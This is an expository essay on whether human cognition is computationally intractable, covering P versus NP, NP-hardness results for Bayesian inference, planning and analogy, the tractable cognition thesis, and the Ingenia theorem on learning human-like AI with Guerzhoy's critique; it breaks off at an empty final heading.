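# Whether Thinking Is Too Hard to Compute: Intractability, the Physical Church-Turing Thesis and the Limits of AI

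## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

A problem is computationally intractable when the number of steps needed to solve it grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could finish. Cognitive scientists' formal models of planning, belief revision, analogy and choice often have this property, needing a number of steps that grows exponentially with the amount of information they take in. Yet people plan their afternoons and choose their dinners in seconds. According to Balasubramanian (2021) in *Brain power*, the brain runs on about 20 watts, a quarter of what his computer drew as he typed.

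Some researchers conclude that AI's successes on narrow tasks will not extend to general intelligence, because the computation needed to solve general problems grows explosively with their size. Others reply that the brain is a physical system and computers can simulate physical systems, so no computational limit can keep AI below human level. Both arguments rely on a few ideas from the theory of computation, and both are easy to overstate.

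*Cognition and Intractability* (2019), a textbook by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, opens with the example of choosing pizza toppings. A customer wants the combination she will like best. With 30 toppings there are 2^30 combinations, just over a billion, and a brain that considered 100 of them per second would need about four months to get through them all. With 40 toppings it would need about 350 years.

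How hard the problem is depends on how it is written down. If the value of a pizza is the sum of the values of its toppings, the customer can go down the list once, taking everything she likes, which takes one step per topping. But then a customer who likes pineapple and likes olives always gets both, even if she hates them together. Letting each pair of toppings raise or lower the total makes the model more believable, but it also makes the problem NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a fast method that always works and most experts think there is none.

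### Turing machines and computability

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. For example, to add one to a binary number, the head starts at the rightmost digit. Whenever it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. When it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops, so 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve).

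With a longer table of rules, a Turing machine can do whatever a laptop can, only more slowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory*, a job that takes t steps on a standard model of the modern computer takes a Turing machine at most on the order of t^3 steps. This is why theorists can apply what they prove about such a primitive device to real computers.

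A function is computable if some Turing machine works out its value for every input in finite time, however long. To show that some functions are not computable, suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. One could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if H predicts a stop and stopping if H predicts a loop. When D is given its own text, H's prediction is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

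A problem can be computable no matter how much time or memory the computation takes. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* criticizes philosophers of mind for often ignoring the difference between problems that are computable and problems that can be solved in a practical amount of time. Its example is a conference that can house only 100 of its 400 invited philosophers, where certain pairs cannot both be chosen. There are about 2 × 10^96 ways to pick the 100. (The paper gives a much smaller number because of an arithmetical error, which doesn't affect its point.) A computer could in principle check them all, so the problem is computable, but at a billion billion checks a second this would still take vastly longer than the universe has existed.

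### How cost grows

Garey and Johnson (1979), in *Computers and Intractability*, measure a method's running time by the longest it takes on any input of a given length. If a fixed power of the input length n, such as n^2 or n^3, bounds this time, the method runs in polynomial time. A running time such as 2^n, which doubles each time n increases by one, is exponential.

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, a method that needs n^3 steps solves a problem of size 60 in 216,000 steps, or about a fifth of a millisecond. A method that needs 2^n steps takes about 1.15 × 10^18 steps, or about 36 years. The web page *Orders of Magnitude*, which reproduces Garey and Johnson's 1979 table of such times, gives 366 centuries for the exponential case because the table is based on a machine that performs only a million steps a second.

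Faster hardware helps the cubic method much more than the exponential one. On a machine a thousand times faster, the cubic method can handle inputs ten times as large in the same amount of time, 600 instead of 60, because 1,000 is 10^3. The exponential method only gets from 60 to about 70, because 1,000 is roughly 2^10. Another thousandfold improvement would take it to about 80.

Theorists therefore call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, and intractable if none does. *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that this convention gives odd results in extreme cases. A method that takes n^1000 steps counts as tractable, though nobody could run it, while one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as intractable, though it would be quick on any input of ordinary size. For the problems people actually study, the convention has mostly agreed with experience.

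### P, NP and reductions

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether two whole numbers share a factor greater than one. Euclid's method of repeated division needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, so a pair of 100-digit numbers takes no more than 500.

NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial") contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not there is a fast way to find one. In the travelling salesman problem, the input is a list of cities, the distances between them and a maximum length, and the question is whether some round trip through all the cities stays within that length. Checking a proposed trip takes only a little addition, but finding one gets harder as the number of cities grows. Garey and Johnson's four-city example allows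 just three different round trips, of lengths 27, 28 and 29, which a person can compare at a glance. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16. Methods faster than trying every route have existed since the 1960s, but their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

Every problem in P is also in NP. The most famous open question in computer science is whether NP contains any others. Nearly everyone in the field expects that it does, which would mean that P does not equal NP.

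This question matters so widely because of reductions. A reduction is a proof that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. Suppose a traveller has a fast program for the travelling salesman problem and wants to know whether a subway network has a round trip that visits each station exactly once. She can treat the stations as cities and set the distance between two of them to 1 if a line links them directly and to 2 if not. With n stations, the round trip exists exactly when the program finds a tour of length n. A fast method for the salesman problem would therefore also solve the subway problem quickly, so the salesman problem is at least as hard as the subway problem.

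A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that the satisfiability problem (SAT) is NP-hard. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a formula true, where the formula is built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments. Once SAT was known to be NP-hard, other researchers could show that a new problem was NP-hard by reducing SAT to it, and they have done this for many problems, including the travelling salesman problem. A polynomial-time method for any one of these problems would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. The claim that NP-hard problems are intractable therefore depends on P not being equal to NP, which nobody has proved.

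### What a hardness proof leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P does not equal NP, no polynomial-time method solves every input of an NP-hard problem correctly. The same problem can be far easier in the average case, meaning on inputs drawn from some stated distribution. Programs now solve many large SAT formulas of practical interest quickly, although SAT is the original NP-hard problem. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the video game Tetris as an example. Some questions about how well one can place a known sequence of blocks are NP-hard, even to answer approximately. But the proof translates logic puzzles into specially designed block sequences, so it doesn't show how hard it is to play well on the random sequences that players get.

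A near-optimal answer can also be easy to compute when the optimal one is not. One example is posting guards at street corners so that every street has a guard at one or both ends. Finding the smallest number of guards is NP-hard, but a simple, fast method never uses more than twice the minimum. For some other problems even a rough approximation is NP-hard, so each problem has to be checked separately. Restricting the inputs can make a hard problem easy too. Checking whether a set of sentences is consistent is hard in general but, as Mole observes, easy when the set is small enough to fit in human working memory. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues look for such restrictions in a model of analogy that is intractable on unrestricted inputs.

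According to Garey and Johnson, work on a problem usually begins with learning that it is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP). The engineer then stops looking for a perfect general method and looks for special cases, methods that are usually fast, or a looser version of the task. Brains may well do the same, but this explains little until someone specifies the restriction or approximation and shows that it still covers what people can do. The sum-of-toppings model of pizza choice, for example, is fast to compute but gets people's choices wrong.

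### Four different claims

The strong physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. Its computability reading sets no limit on how long the simulation can take. Its efficiency reading, also called the extended Church-Turing thesis, requires the simulation to be at most polynomially slower than the process.

The claim that the mind is too hard to compute can mean any of four things, and people often use arguments for one to support another.

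The most radical claim is that the brain does something no Turing machine can do. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have both defended versions of it. Anyone who accepts it and takes the brain to be a physical system must reject the strong thesis, even on the computability reading. If the claim is true, no program on a digital computer could reproduce this ability, however fast it ran or however much data it had, though a machine that used the same physics as the brain still might. Logical arguments about what people can know are relevant to this claim, as are physics and neuroscience. NP-hardness proofs for tasks like the travelling salesman problem are not relevant, because a Turing machine can solve such tasks by exhaustive search, given enough time.

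A different claim is that the problems minds face are intractable. Taken alone, this applies equally to brains and computers. If P does not equal NP and the efficiency reading holds, neither a brain nor a computer can solve an NP-hard problem quickly on every input, so people who seem to solve one must be doing something else. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, van Rooij (2008) sets out the view that this limit constrains psychological theories: because minds have limited resources, the functions they compute must be tractable, and any theory that implies otherwise needs revising. For AI, the intractability claim would rule out a perfect general problem-solver. It would also suggest that systems that do well on small problems will fail as the problems grow, but the same applies to people, and the claim gives no reason to think that machines will fail sooner.

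Hardness proofs are only part of the evidence, since we also need to know which inputs people meet in ordinary life. According to Mole, a natural problem would challenge the usual computational explanations of thinking only if it were hard in a good share of the cases people encounter, stayed hard when errors of the size people make are accepted, and stayed hard for methods that rely on chance. He reports that results on the average-case difficulty of such problems remain hard to obtain. Experiments that give people and AI models problems of varying size and difficulty can supply some of the evidence that the proofs lack.

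Running a mind may be tractable even if finding the program for one is not. Similarly, a 60-bit password takes a moment to type, but someone guessing a billion passwords a second may need 36 years to find it. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examine three proposals for making cognition tractable. The first is that minds make the best use of limited computation, the second that they use a toolbox of simple rules, and the third that they consist of many specialised modules. All three appeal to evolution to explain how minds came to be this way, and the paper argues that each merely moves the intractable problem from the thinker to the evolutionary process that designed the thinker. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a human-level program might exist and run on affordable hardware while engineers have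 no reliable way to find it. Van Rooij and other colleagues have since argued for this with a formal problem they call AI-by-Learning. Evolution did find such a program, which shows that a search can succeed whatever the worst case may be, but not how much computation it takes. Judging the claim about AI therefore requires evidence on whether the assumptions of the hardness proofs match the way developers train AI systems, and on how far training has got in practice.

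The last claim is that human-level AI is feasible but hard problems will stop it from going much further. A planner that searches every combination of yes-or-no decisions can handle only about ten more decisions with a thousand times more computing, and on this view much of what a superhuman intelligence would need to do resembles that search. If so, the claim counts against forecasts of runaway improvement, but not against machines that do everything people do. It depends on how far AI can surpass human performance on valuable tasks without exact solutions, and on how steeply the computing needed for each further improvement rises. Nothing in complexity theory makes the human level special, so we need measurements on particular tasks to find out whether such a limit lies just above human ability or far above it.

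## Mathematical results on how hard thinking is

Researchers have proved that several well-known models of thinking are NP-hard, including models of probabilistic reasoning, planning, visual search and analogy. Each proof concerns a formal problem, defined exactly by its inputs and the correct output for each. The implications for people depend on whether they solve the problem the model describes and on which inputs they encounter.

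### Reasoning with probabilities

A doctor who wants to know how likely malaria is in a patient with a fever could in principle consult a table that gives a probability for every combination of illnesses, symptoms and circumstances. But for 100 yes-or-no variables the table needs 2^100 rows, about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many for any brain to store or add up.

A Bayesian network stores the same knowledge more compactly. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and each variable has a table. If flu and malaria both point to fever, fever's table has four rows, each giving the chance of fever for one combination of flu and malaria. If no variable has more than five arrows pointing to it, the 100 tables together have at most 3,200 rows.

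The inference problem is to compute how probable each value of one variable in a Bayesian network is, given the observed values of some others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is because a network can encode a SAT formula. Each variable of the formula becomes a network variable that is true or false with equal probability. Further variables represent the "and", "or" and "not" operations, and the last one represents the truth of the whole formula. The probability that this last variable is true is above zero exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so a fast method for exact inference would also solve SAT quickly.

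A compact description doesn't guarantee a quick answer to other questions either. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows that it is NP-hard to find the single most probable set of values for all the variables, which amounts to the best overall explanation of what someone has observed. This holds even when the size of the network's tables grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

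How much computation inference takes depends on how the variables are connected. In a chain of 100 variables, where each influences only the next, a program can work out the probability of the second from the first, then the third from the second, and reach the last after 99 short steps. Loops make this harder because the program has to keep track of several variables at once.

Treewidth measures roughly how many variables must be grouped together to arrange a network as a tree. To find it, one first links any two variables that influence a common third variable, and ignores the direction of the arrows. One then covers the network with overlapping groups of variables, arranged in a tree. Every linked pair must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in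 the arrangement that makes this group as small as possible. A chain has treewidth 1, because groups of two neighbours are enough.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the standard method takes time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. With a treewidth of 5, the largest group has six variables, with 2^6 = 64 combinations of values. About 100 such groups cover the network, so the program fills in roughly 6,400 table entries instead of 10^30. With a treewidth of 50, a single group could need 2 × 10^15 entries.

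This is an example of fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the size of the input, k (the parameter) is some other feature of the input, c is a constant, and f can grow arbitrarily fast. In the Bayesian case, k is the treewidth, f(k) is about 2^(k+1), and c is 1. Large inputs are manageable as long as k stays small. A running time of n^k doesn't qualify, because the exponent of n grows with k. With n = 100 and k = 5, n^k is ten billion steps.

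Finding the best arrangement of groups is itself NP-hard, according to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014). But for any fixed treewidth, a program can find it in time proportional to the number of variables (*Parameterized Complexity Results for Exact Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, 2014).

Many networks have a large treewidth. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) cites a theorem that random networks with more than a certain number of links per variable almost surely have a treewidth proportional to their size. Orderly networks can also have a large treewidth. If each point in a square image depends on its four neighbours, the treewidth equals the width of the image, so the standard method fails on an image of 100 by 100 points.

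Other features of a network's shape cannot replace small treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues prove that no method handles arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time, assuming that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012) show that for a closely related kind of network without arrows, any family of shapes with ever larger treewidth becomes hard for some choice of probabilities, even if all the variables are yes-or-no. Their general proof relied on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and on a conjecture in graph theory that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy later proved. A method might still be fast on such networks if it exploits the particular probabilities in them.

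### Planning, visual search and analogy

In classical planning, the input is a list of facts that hold at the start, a goal, and a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects. The question is whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It is therefore NP-hard, and most theorists expect it to be harder than any problem in NP.

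One reason is that even the shortest plan can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,023 moves for ten discs and about 10^18 for 60.

Planning gets easier if actions never undo anything and never require a fact to be false. A program can then perform every available action until nothing new becomes true, and check whether it has reached the goal. Even then, finding the shortest plan remains NP-hard. Ordinary actions also do undo things, such as cooking, which uses up eggs, and buying more eggs, which uses up money.

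In 1990, John Tsotsos analyzed how hard it is to find a target in an image. Each point of the image has one number for how poorly it matches the target and another for how well. The task is to decide whether some set of points has a total mismatch below one threshold and a total match above another. If the searcher can't use knowledge of the target to narrow down the candidates, any set of points might be the answer, and the problem is NP-complete. If that knowledge guides the search, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the image. Tsotsos argued from results like these that a visual system needs attention and other ways of cutting down the search.

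His hardness result is weaker evidence about brains than it looks. The proof uses a reduction from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. That problem is hard only when the numbers can have many digits. If each measurement can take only 100 levels, a standard method solves the search problem in polynomial time. With a realistic limit on the precision of neurons, the proof would therefore no longer rule out unguided search, although the search might still be too slow for a large image.

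Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory holds that people draw analogies by matching relations in one domain to relations in another, as when they compare an atom to the solar system. Each domain is represented as a diagram in which relations point to the objects or simpler relations they connect. It is NP-hard to find the best consistent matching between two diagrams, which is roughly the one that preserves the most higher-order relations, such as one fact causing another. Two diagrams with six nodes each allow 13,327 matchings, and with 18 nodes each the number exceeds the number of seconds since the universe began.

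Earlier work had suggested that some analogies might take a program much longer than others because their diagrams were flat, with few relations between relations, or repeated the same relations too often. Others had suggested that working memory keeps human analogies manageable by limiting how many things a single relation connects. Van Rooij and colleagues showed that none of these features is enough to explain the difficulty, because the problem stays intractable even if each relation connects only a few things, labels rarely repeat and the diagrams have little depth. Their result relies on a standard assumption similar to P not equalling NP.

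Having few objects does make the best matching easier to find. The comparison of atom and solar system has two objects on each side. A comparison between a composer and a general, on which the program was slow, has six on each side, although its diagrams are about the same size overall. Roughly, a program can try every way of pairing the objects, and each pairing determines most of how the relations line up. If the program may leave some objects unmatched, it has seven pairings to try with two objects on each side and 13,327 with six. If structure-mapping theory is right, people should therefore either struggle with analogies between many objects or do something other than find the best matching.

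### What an intractable model says about the mind

Cognitive scientists broadly agree that intractability counts against a model of the mind, according to *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016), but they disagree about the remedy. Van Rooij's tractable cognition thesis, which she and her co-authors developed further in the 2019 textbook, holds that a model misdescribes what people do if it needs exponential time for something they manage in seconds. This argument relies on the efficiency reading of the strong physical Church-Turing thesis.

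*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) compares the two main versions of the tractable cognition thesis. The older one requires that people's cognitive functions be computable in polynomial time. Van Rooij prefers to require fixed-parameter tractability, which allows functions that are hard in general but easy whenever some feature of the input is small. On her version, Bayesian inference could be part of a good theory of perception if the theory also included the testable claim that people's mental networks have small treewidth.

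Many psychologists prefer to keep the intractable model and add that people use heuristics, quick rules that usually work. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that this fails as an explanation and that theorists should revise the model instead. For example, the customer choosing pizza toppings that affect each other's taste might add one topping at a time as long as the pizza gets better, which is quick but can miss the best combination. If it does, the theory that people choose the best combination is false, and the shortcut can't explain how they choose it. A better theory would describe the pizzas the shortcut picks, or the menus on which it always finds the best combination.

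A related defence is that people only behave as if they were optimising, whatever goes on in their heads. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) examined five readings of "as if" and concluded that none avoids the problem. This seems right if the theory claims that people's choices match the optimum on every input, because any process that produced those choices would be solving an intractable problem.

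However, the demand for revision is modest. A theorist can meet it by limiting the model to ordinary situations rather than contrived ones, as long as she specifies which situations are ordinary. Tractability is also only weak evidence for a model, since many tractable functions have nothing to do with people, and a polynomial running time such as n^20 would be too slow for a brain.

Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, extend the thesis from human minds to AI, where it restricts machines no more than it restricts people. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that nobody can feasibly learn a human-like program from data. This claim needs a separate proof.

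### Whether approximation solves the problem

The most common reply to hardness results, that people don't need exact answers, works for some problems but not all. Herbert Simon, who made bounded rationality famous, held that intelligent systems must handle most tasks by approximate methods. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, as exact inference is.

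An approximation here can be absolute or relative. An absolute approximation lies within a fixed distance of the true probability, say 0.1 either way. A relative approximation lies within a fixed factor of it, say between half and double. A relative approximation is zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so anyone who can compute one can tell whether the probability is zero, which is enough to solve SAT.

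Absolute approximation is easier when there are no observations, because a program can simulate the network many times and count how often the event occurs. With observations, the program would have to discard every run that contradicts them, which may be nearly all the runs.

No cleverer method works in general, because a method that quickly estimated probabilities, even with errors of up to 0.49, could be used to solve SAT quickly. A program can take the network that encodes a SAT formula, add the observation that the formula is true, and request an estimate of the probability that the first variable is true. If the formula has any satisfying assignments, an estimate of at least 0.5 means that the actual probability is above zero, so at least one of them makes the variable true. A lower estimate means that the actual probability is below one, so at least one makes it false. The program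 fixes the variable accordingly and moves on to the next. After one estimate per variable, it has a full assignment and can quickly check whether this satisfies the formula.

Using randomness doesn't remove the difficulty. Huggins explains that a fast randomised method that was right with high probability would give fast randomised methods for every problem in NP, and theorists have good reason to doubt that those exist. This also applies to the suggestion that minds draw samples from the probabilities they need instead of calculating them, because anyone who could quickly draw fair samples in every network could count them and get an absolute approximation.

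To make approximation feasible, one again has to restrict the inputs. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that the hardness result covers networks whose conditional probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero. For networks without such extremes, they found a fast randomised method. It requires a limit on how much the probability of a value changes with the variables that influence it, measured as the ratio of the highest probability to the lowest. If the chance of fever ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the patient's illnesses, the ratio is 4. The method holds the observed variables fixed, simulates the rest, and weights each run by how well it fits the observations. When the ratios are moderate, a few heavily weighted runs can't outweigh all the others.

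But the ratios of different observations multiply. Ten observations with a ratio of 4 can make the weights differ by a factor of about a million, and 50 can make them differ by a factor of about 10^30. So the guarantee is much more useful to someone with a handful of clues than to someone looking at a crowded street. It also doesn't cover near-certainties, which are common in everyday knowledge, such as that unsupported objects fall or that a locked door doesn't open without a key. Perhaps people's networks avoid the worst case in some other way, but saying only that they approximate doesn't explain how.

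The same difficulty arises in logic. One problem is to choose values for variables so that as many statements as possible on a list are true. Each statement mentions three different variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Only one of the eight combinations of values for its variables makes a statement false, so setting each variable by a coin flip makes seven-eighths of the statements true on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard, even for lists on which all the statements can be true together.

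### Mole's argument

In *The Unexplained Intellect*, Mole argues that such results create a puzzle about how anyone could explain human intelligence. He makes three assumptions. The first is the strong physical Church-Turing thesis on its computability reading, the second is a version of its efficiency reading that makes an exception for quantum systems, and the third is that P does not equal NP. He thinks brains are too warm and too large for the quantum exception to help them. In a post introducing the book, he acknowledges that none of the three assumptions can currently be proved, and that the first two depend on what the laws of physics happen to be.

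Given these assumptions, if a task would take a Turing machine vastly longer than the universe has existed, no brain can complete it either. Mole's example is printing every way of colouring a 20-by-20 grid in black and white, of which there are 2^400, or about 10^120. The limit applies to any ordinary physical process, not only to classical computer programs.

The task that matters for minds is keeping beliefs consistent. In another post about *The Unexplained Intellect*, Mole accepts that people do this imperfectly and rarely face the trickiest cases, but he denies that this resolves the difficulty. Some problems remain hard even when approximate answers are enough, and some have hard cases that no method can avoid better than chance. If intelligence consists in keeping beliefs consistent, it therefore depends on repeated luck, and nobody knows how likely that luck is.

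He concludes that computation over stored beliefs can't be the whole explanation. In his overview of *The Unexplained Intellect*, he proposes instead that "epistemic encounters" between thinkers and their surroundings are more basic than states of knowledge.

Van Rooij would instead say the mistake is assuming that people solve the general consistency problem at all. This seems the better diagnosis, because people hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing, so there may be no general success to explain. Unknown odds could also be good ones. Mole's alternative can't make a hard problem easy, because his second assumption applies to encounters with the world as much as to calculations in the head. It can replace the problem with an easier one. For example, someone who opens the fridge doesn't have to deduce whether there is any milk, but a computer with a camera can look in the fridge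 too.

### The inputs people actually meet

Both arguments depend on facts that the proofs don't establish. *A Basic Parameterized Complexity Primer* notes that in real life we always know more about a problem than its size. Its inputs usually have some structure, which a fast method may be able to use. In the Bayesian case, the relevant facts are the treewidth of the networks people reason with, how extreme the probabilities in those networks are, and how many observations come in at once. For analogy, the relevant fact is the number of objects.

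Parameters such as treewidth are hard to measure because the inputs depend partly on how a person represents the problem. A doctor who treats two illnesses as one syndrome has a different network from a colleague who separates them, and the networks may differ in treewidth even though both doctors see the same patients. A theorist who chooses the representation afterwards can make almost any model look tractable, so she has to fix it in advance and use it to predict which problems people will find hard.

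Some models already allow this. In one Bayesian model of how people work out each other's goals, inference is generally hard when the person they are watching has many goals at once, but it becomes tractable if one combination of goals is far more probable than the others. Researchers can vary the number of goals and how obvious they are, then test whether observers slow down or make mistakes under the conditions that make inference hard in the model.

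## The proof that a human-like mind cannot be learned from data

Even if everything a mind computes is tractable, the program that computes it could be intractable to find. Developers build current AI systems with machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a program until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that this approach can't produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, the imaginary engineer in their thought experiment.

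### Dr. Ingenia's task

In the proof, an imaginary engineer called Dr. Ingenia wants a program that behaves like a person, and her conditions are far better than any real engineer's. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no measurement error or sampling bias. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Assuming that human thinking is a form of computation, the program she wants is guaranteed to exist, and it may even run quickly. If her task is still intractable, the reasoning goes, the task real engineers face must be at least as hard.

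AI-by-Learning is the formal version of this task. Situations are strings of n zeros and ones, so n measures how much information a situation contains. Behaviours are strings of some other fixed length. B is the set of all behaviours, and for each situation s, the set B_s contains the behaviours that a person might show there. The distribution D determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up among the examples. Ingenia receives a way of drawing examples from D and a whole number K, which limits the length of her program and stands for the memory she has available. She must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

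Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that, in a randomly drawn situation, A does something a person might do. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the chance level, the share of all behaviours that would pass as human, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. Ingenia might draw unrepresentative examples, so her method only has to succeed with probability δ(n).

Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as each stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. Theorists call such functions non-negligible. Suppose 256 of 1,024 possible behaviours would be human-like in any given situation, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. If each situation is n = 100 bits long and ε(n) = 1/n^2, a program needs to get only 25.01% of situations right.

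### The reduction

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to people. Its input is a number k and a way of drawing pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The input is guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of length at most k predicts y noticeably better than a coin flip, however long it runs. The task is to tell which. In the second case, no such program is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n). If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, such a program can beat a coin flip by at most 1/2^100.

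Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that even telling a perfect pattern from no pattern is NP-hard, which settled a question Ker-I Ko raised some 30 years earlier. Hirahara's reduction uses random choices, so the intractability depends on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, namely that fast randomised methods can't solve every problem in NP either.

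Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each x as a situation, each y as a behaviour and k as the length limit K. They would run the method, test the resulting program on fresh pairs, repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score. They would answer "perfect" if that program did noticeably better than a coin flip, and "chance" otherwise.

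When a perfect program exists, each run of Ingenia's method has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program that beats chance, so enough runs will almost surely produce one. If δ(n) is 1%, for example, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 4 in 100,000. When no program of length k beats chance, nothing the method produces can beat it either, because K rules out longer programs. The tests only have to be large enough to distinguish programs that beat chance from those that don't. On a million fresh pairs, a cutoff of 50.5% will almost certainly separate a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time.

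All of this takes polynomial time. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem, and if the NP-hard problem has no such method, AI-by-Learning is intractable.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that no existing AI system can have solved the learning problem, because each came out of a procedure that finished in a reasonable time. In their view, such systems are at best "decoys", which seem human in casual use but go wrong in exponentially many situations. Better systems would then keep impressing people until someone tests them rigorously. The same is supposed to hold for models of single capacities such as language or perception, because each of these already has to cope with an unlimited range of situations.

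According to the same paper, building a mind piece by piece would not avoid the problem. If engineers could quickly learn each part and quickly fit the parts together, they could quickly produce the whole, which would contradict the theorem. So at least one of these steps must be intractable.

Some of the same researchers restated the argument in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They added that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. No proof of NP-hardness can support that forecast, because such a proof doesn't establish how many years a computation would take for any particular input size n.

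### Which distribution the proof is about

The most serious objection concerns the distribution D. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. In Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D comes from Perfect-vs-Chance and can be any distribution from which a program can draw examples in polynomial time. Ingenia's method might work well on human behaviour but fail on these artificial distributions. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would disappear.

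Guerzhoy points out that the paper's appendix requires the method to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The reduction is valid under that definition, but AI-by-Learning is then the problem of learning any pattern that a short, fast program could produce, which is not specific to minds. Computer scientists have believed since the 1980s that no fast method can solve that problem.

To show that the argument has gone wrong, he applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" throughout the proof changes none of the mathematical steps. It would follow that no fast method can learn to classify the photographs even slightly better than chance, yet in 2012 a neural network learned to do far better than that. The same reasoning would also make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness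 is above or below the midpoint, which is easy.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-hard. Some SAT formulas have a structure that makes them easy, such as those in which every clause has only two variables. Given its complexity assumption, the Ingenia theorem establishes that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is a distribution on which they all fail.

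Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than a real engineer's in several ways, but she also has to be able to learn every distribution, which no real engineer needs to do. Guerzhoy therefore rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI.

The problem is easier to see given the theorem's low standard for success, which is to do better than chance. Suppose a program has to continue an English text by one word from a vocabulary of 50,000, and 100 of those words would be acceptable at any given point. A random choice would then be acceptable 0.2% of the time. A one-line program that always answers "the" does much better, because roughly one word in 20 in ordinary English is "the". That program is a long way from having a mind, but it meets the theorem's standard on this piece of human behaviour. Yet van Rooij and colleagues claim that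 existing AI systems fail to meet even that standard.

Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that the distribution D isn't completely arbitrary, because a program must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a post by van Rooij on the social network X treat this restriction as significant. But he argues that it excludes far too little, since it would also allow a distribution in which people respond to everything with ungrammatical gibberish.

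Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. The main text of *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* presents the theorem as established and doesn't discuss his objection.

### What a repaired proof would need

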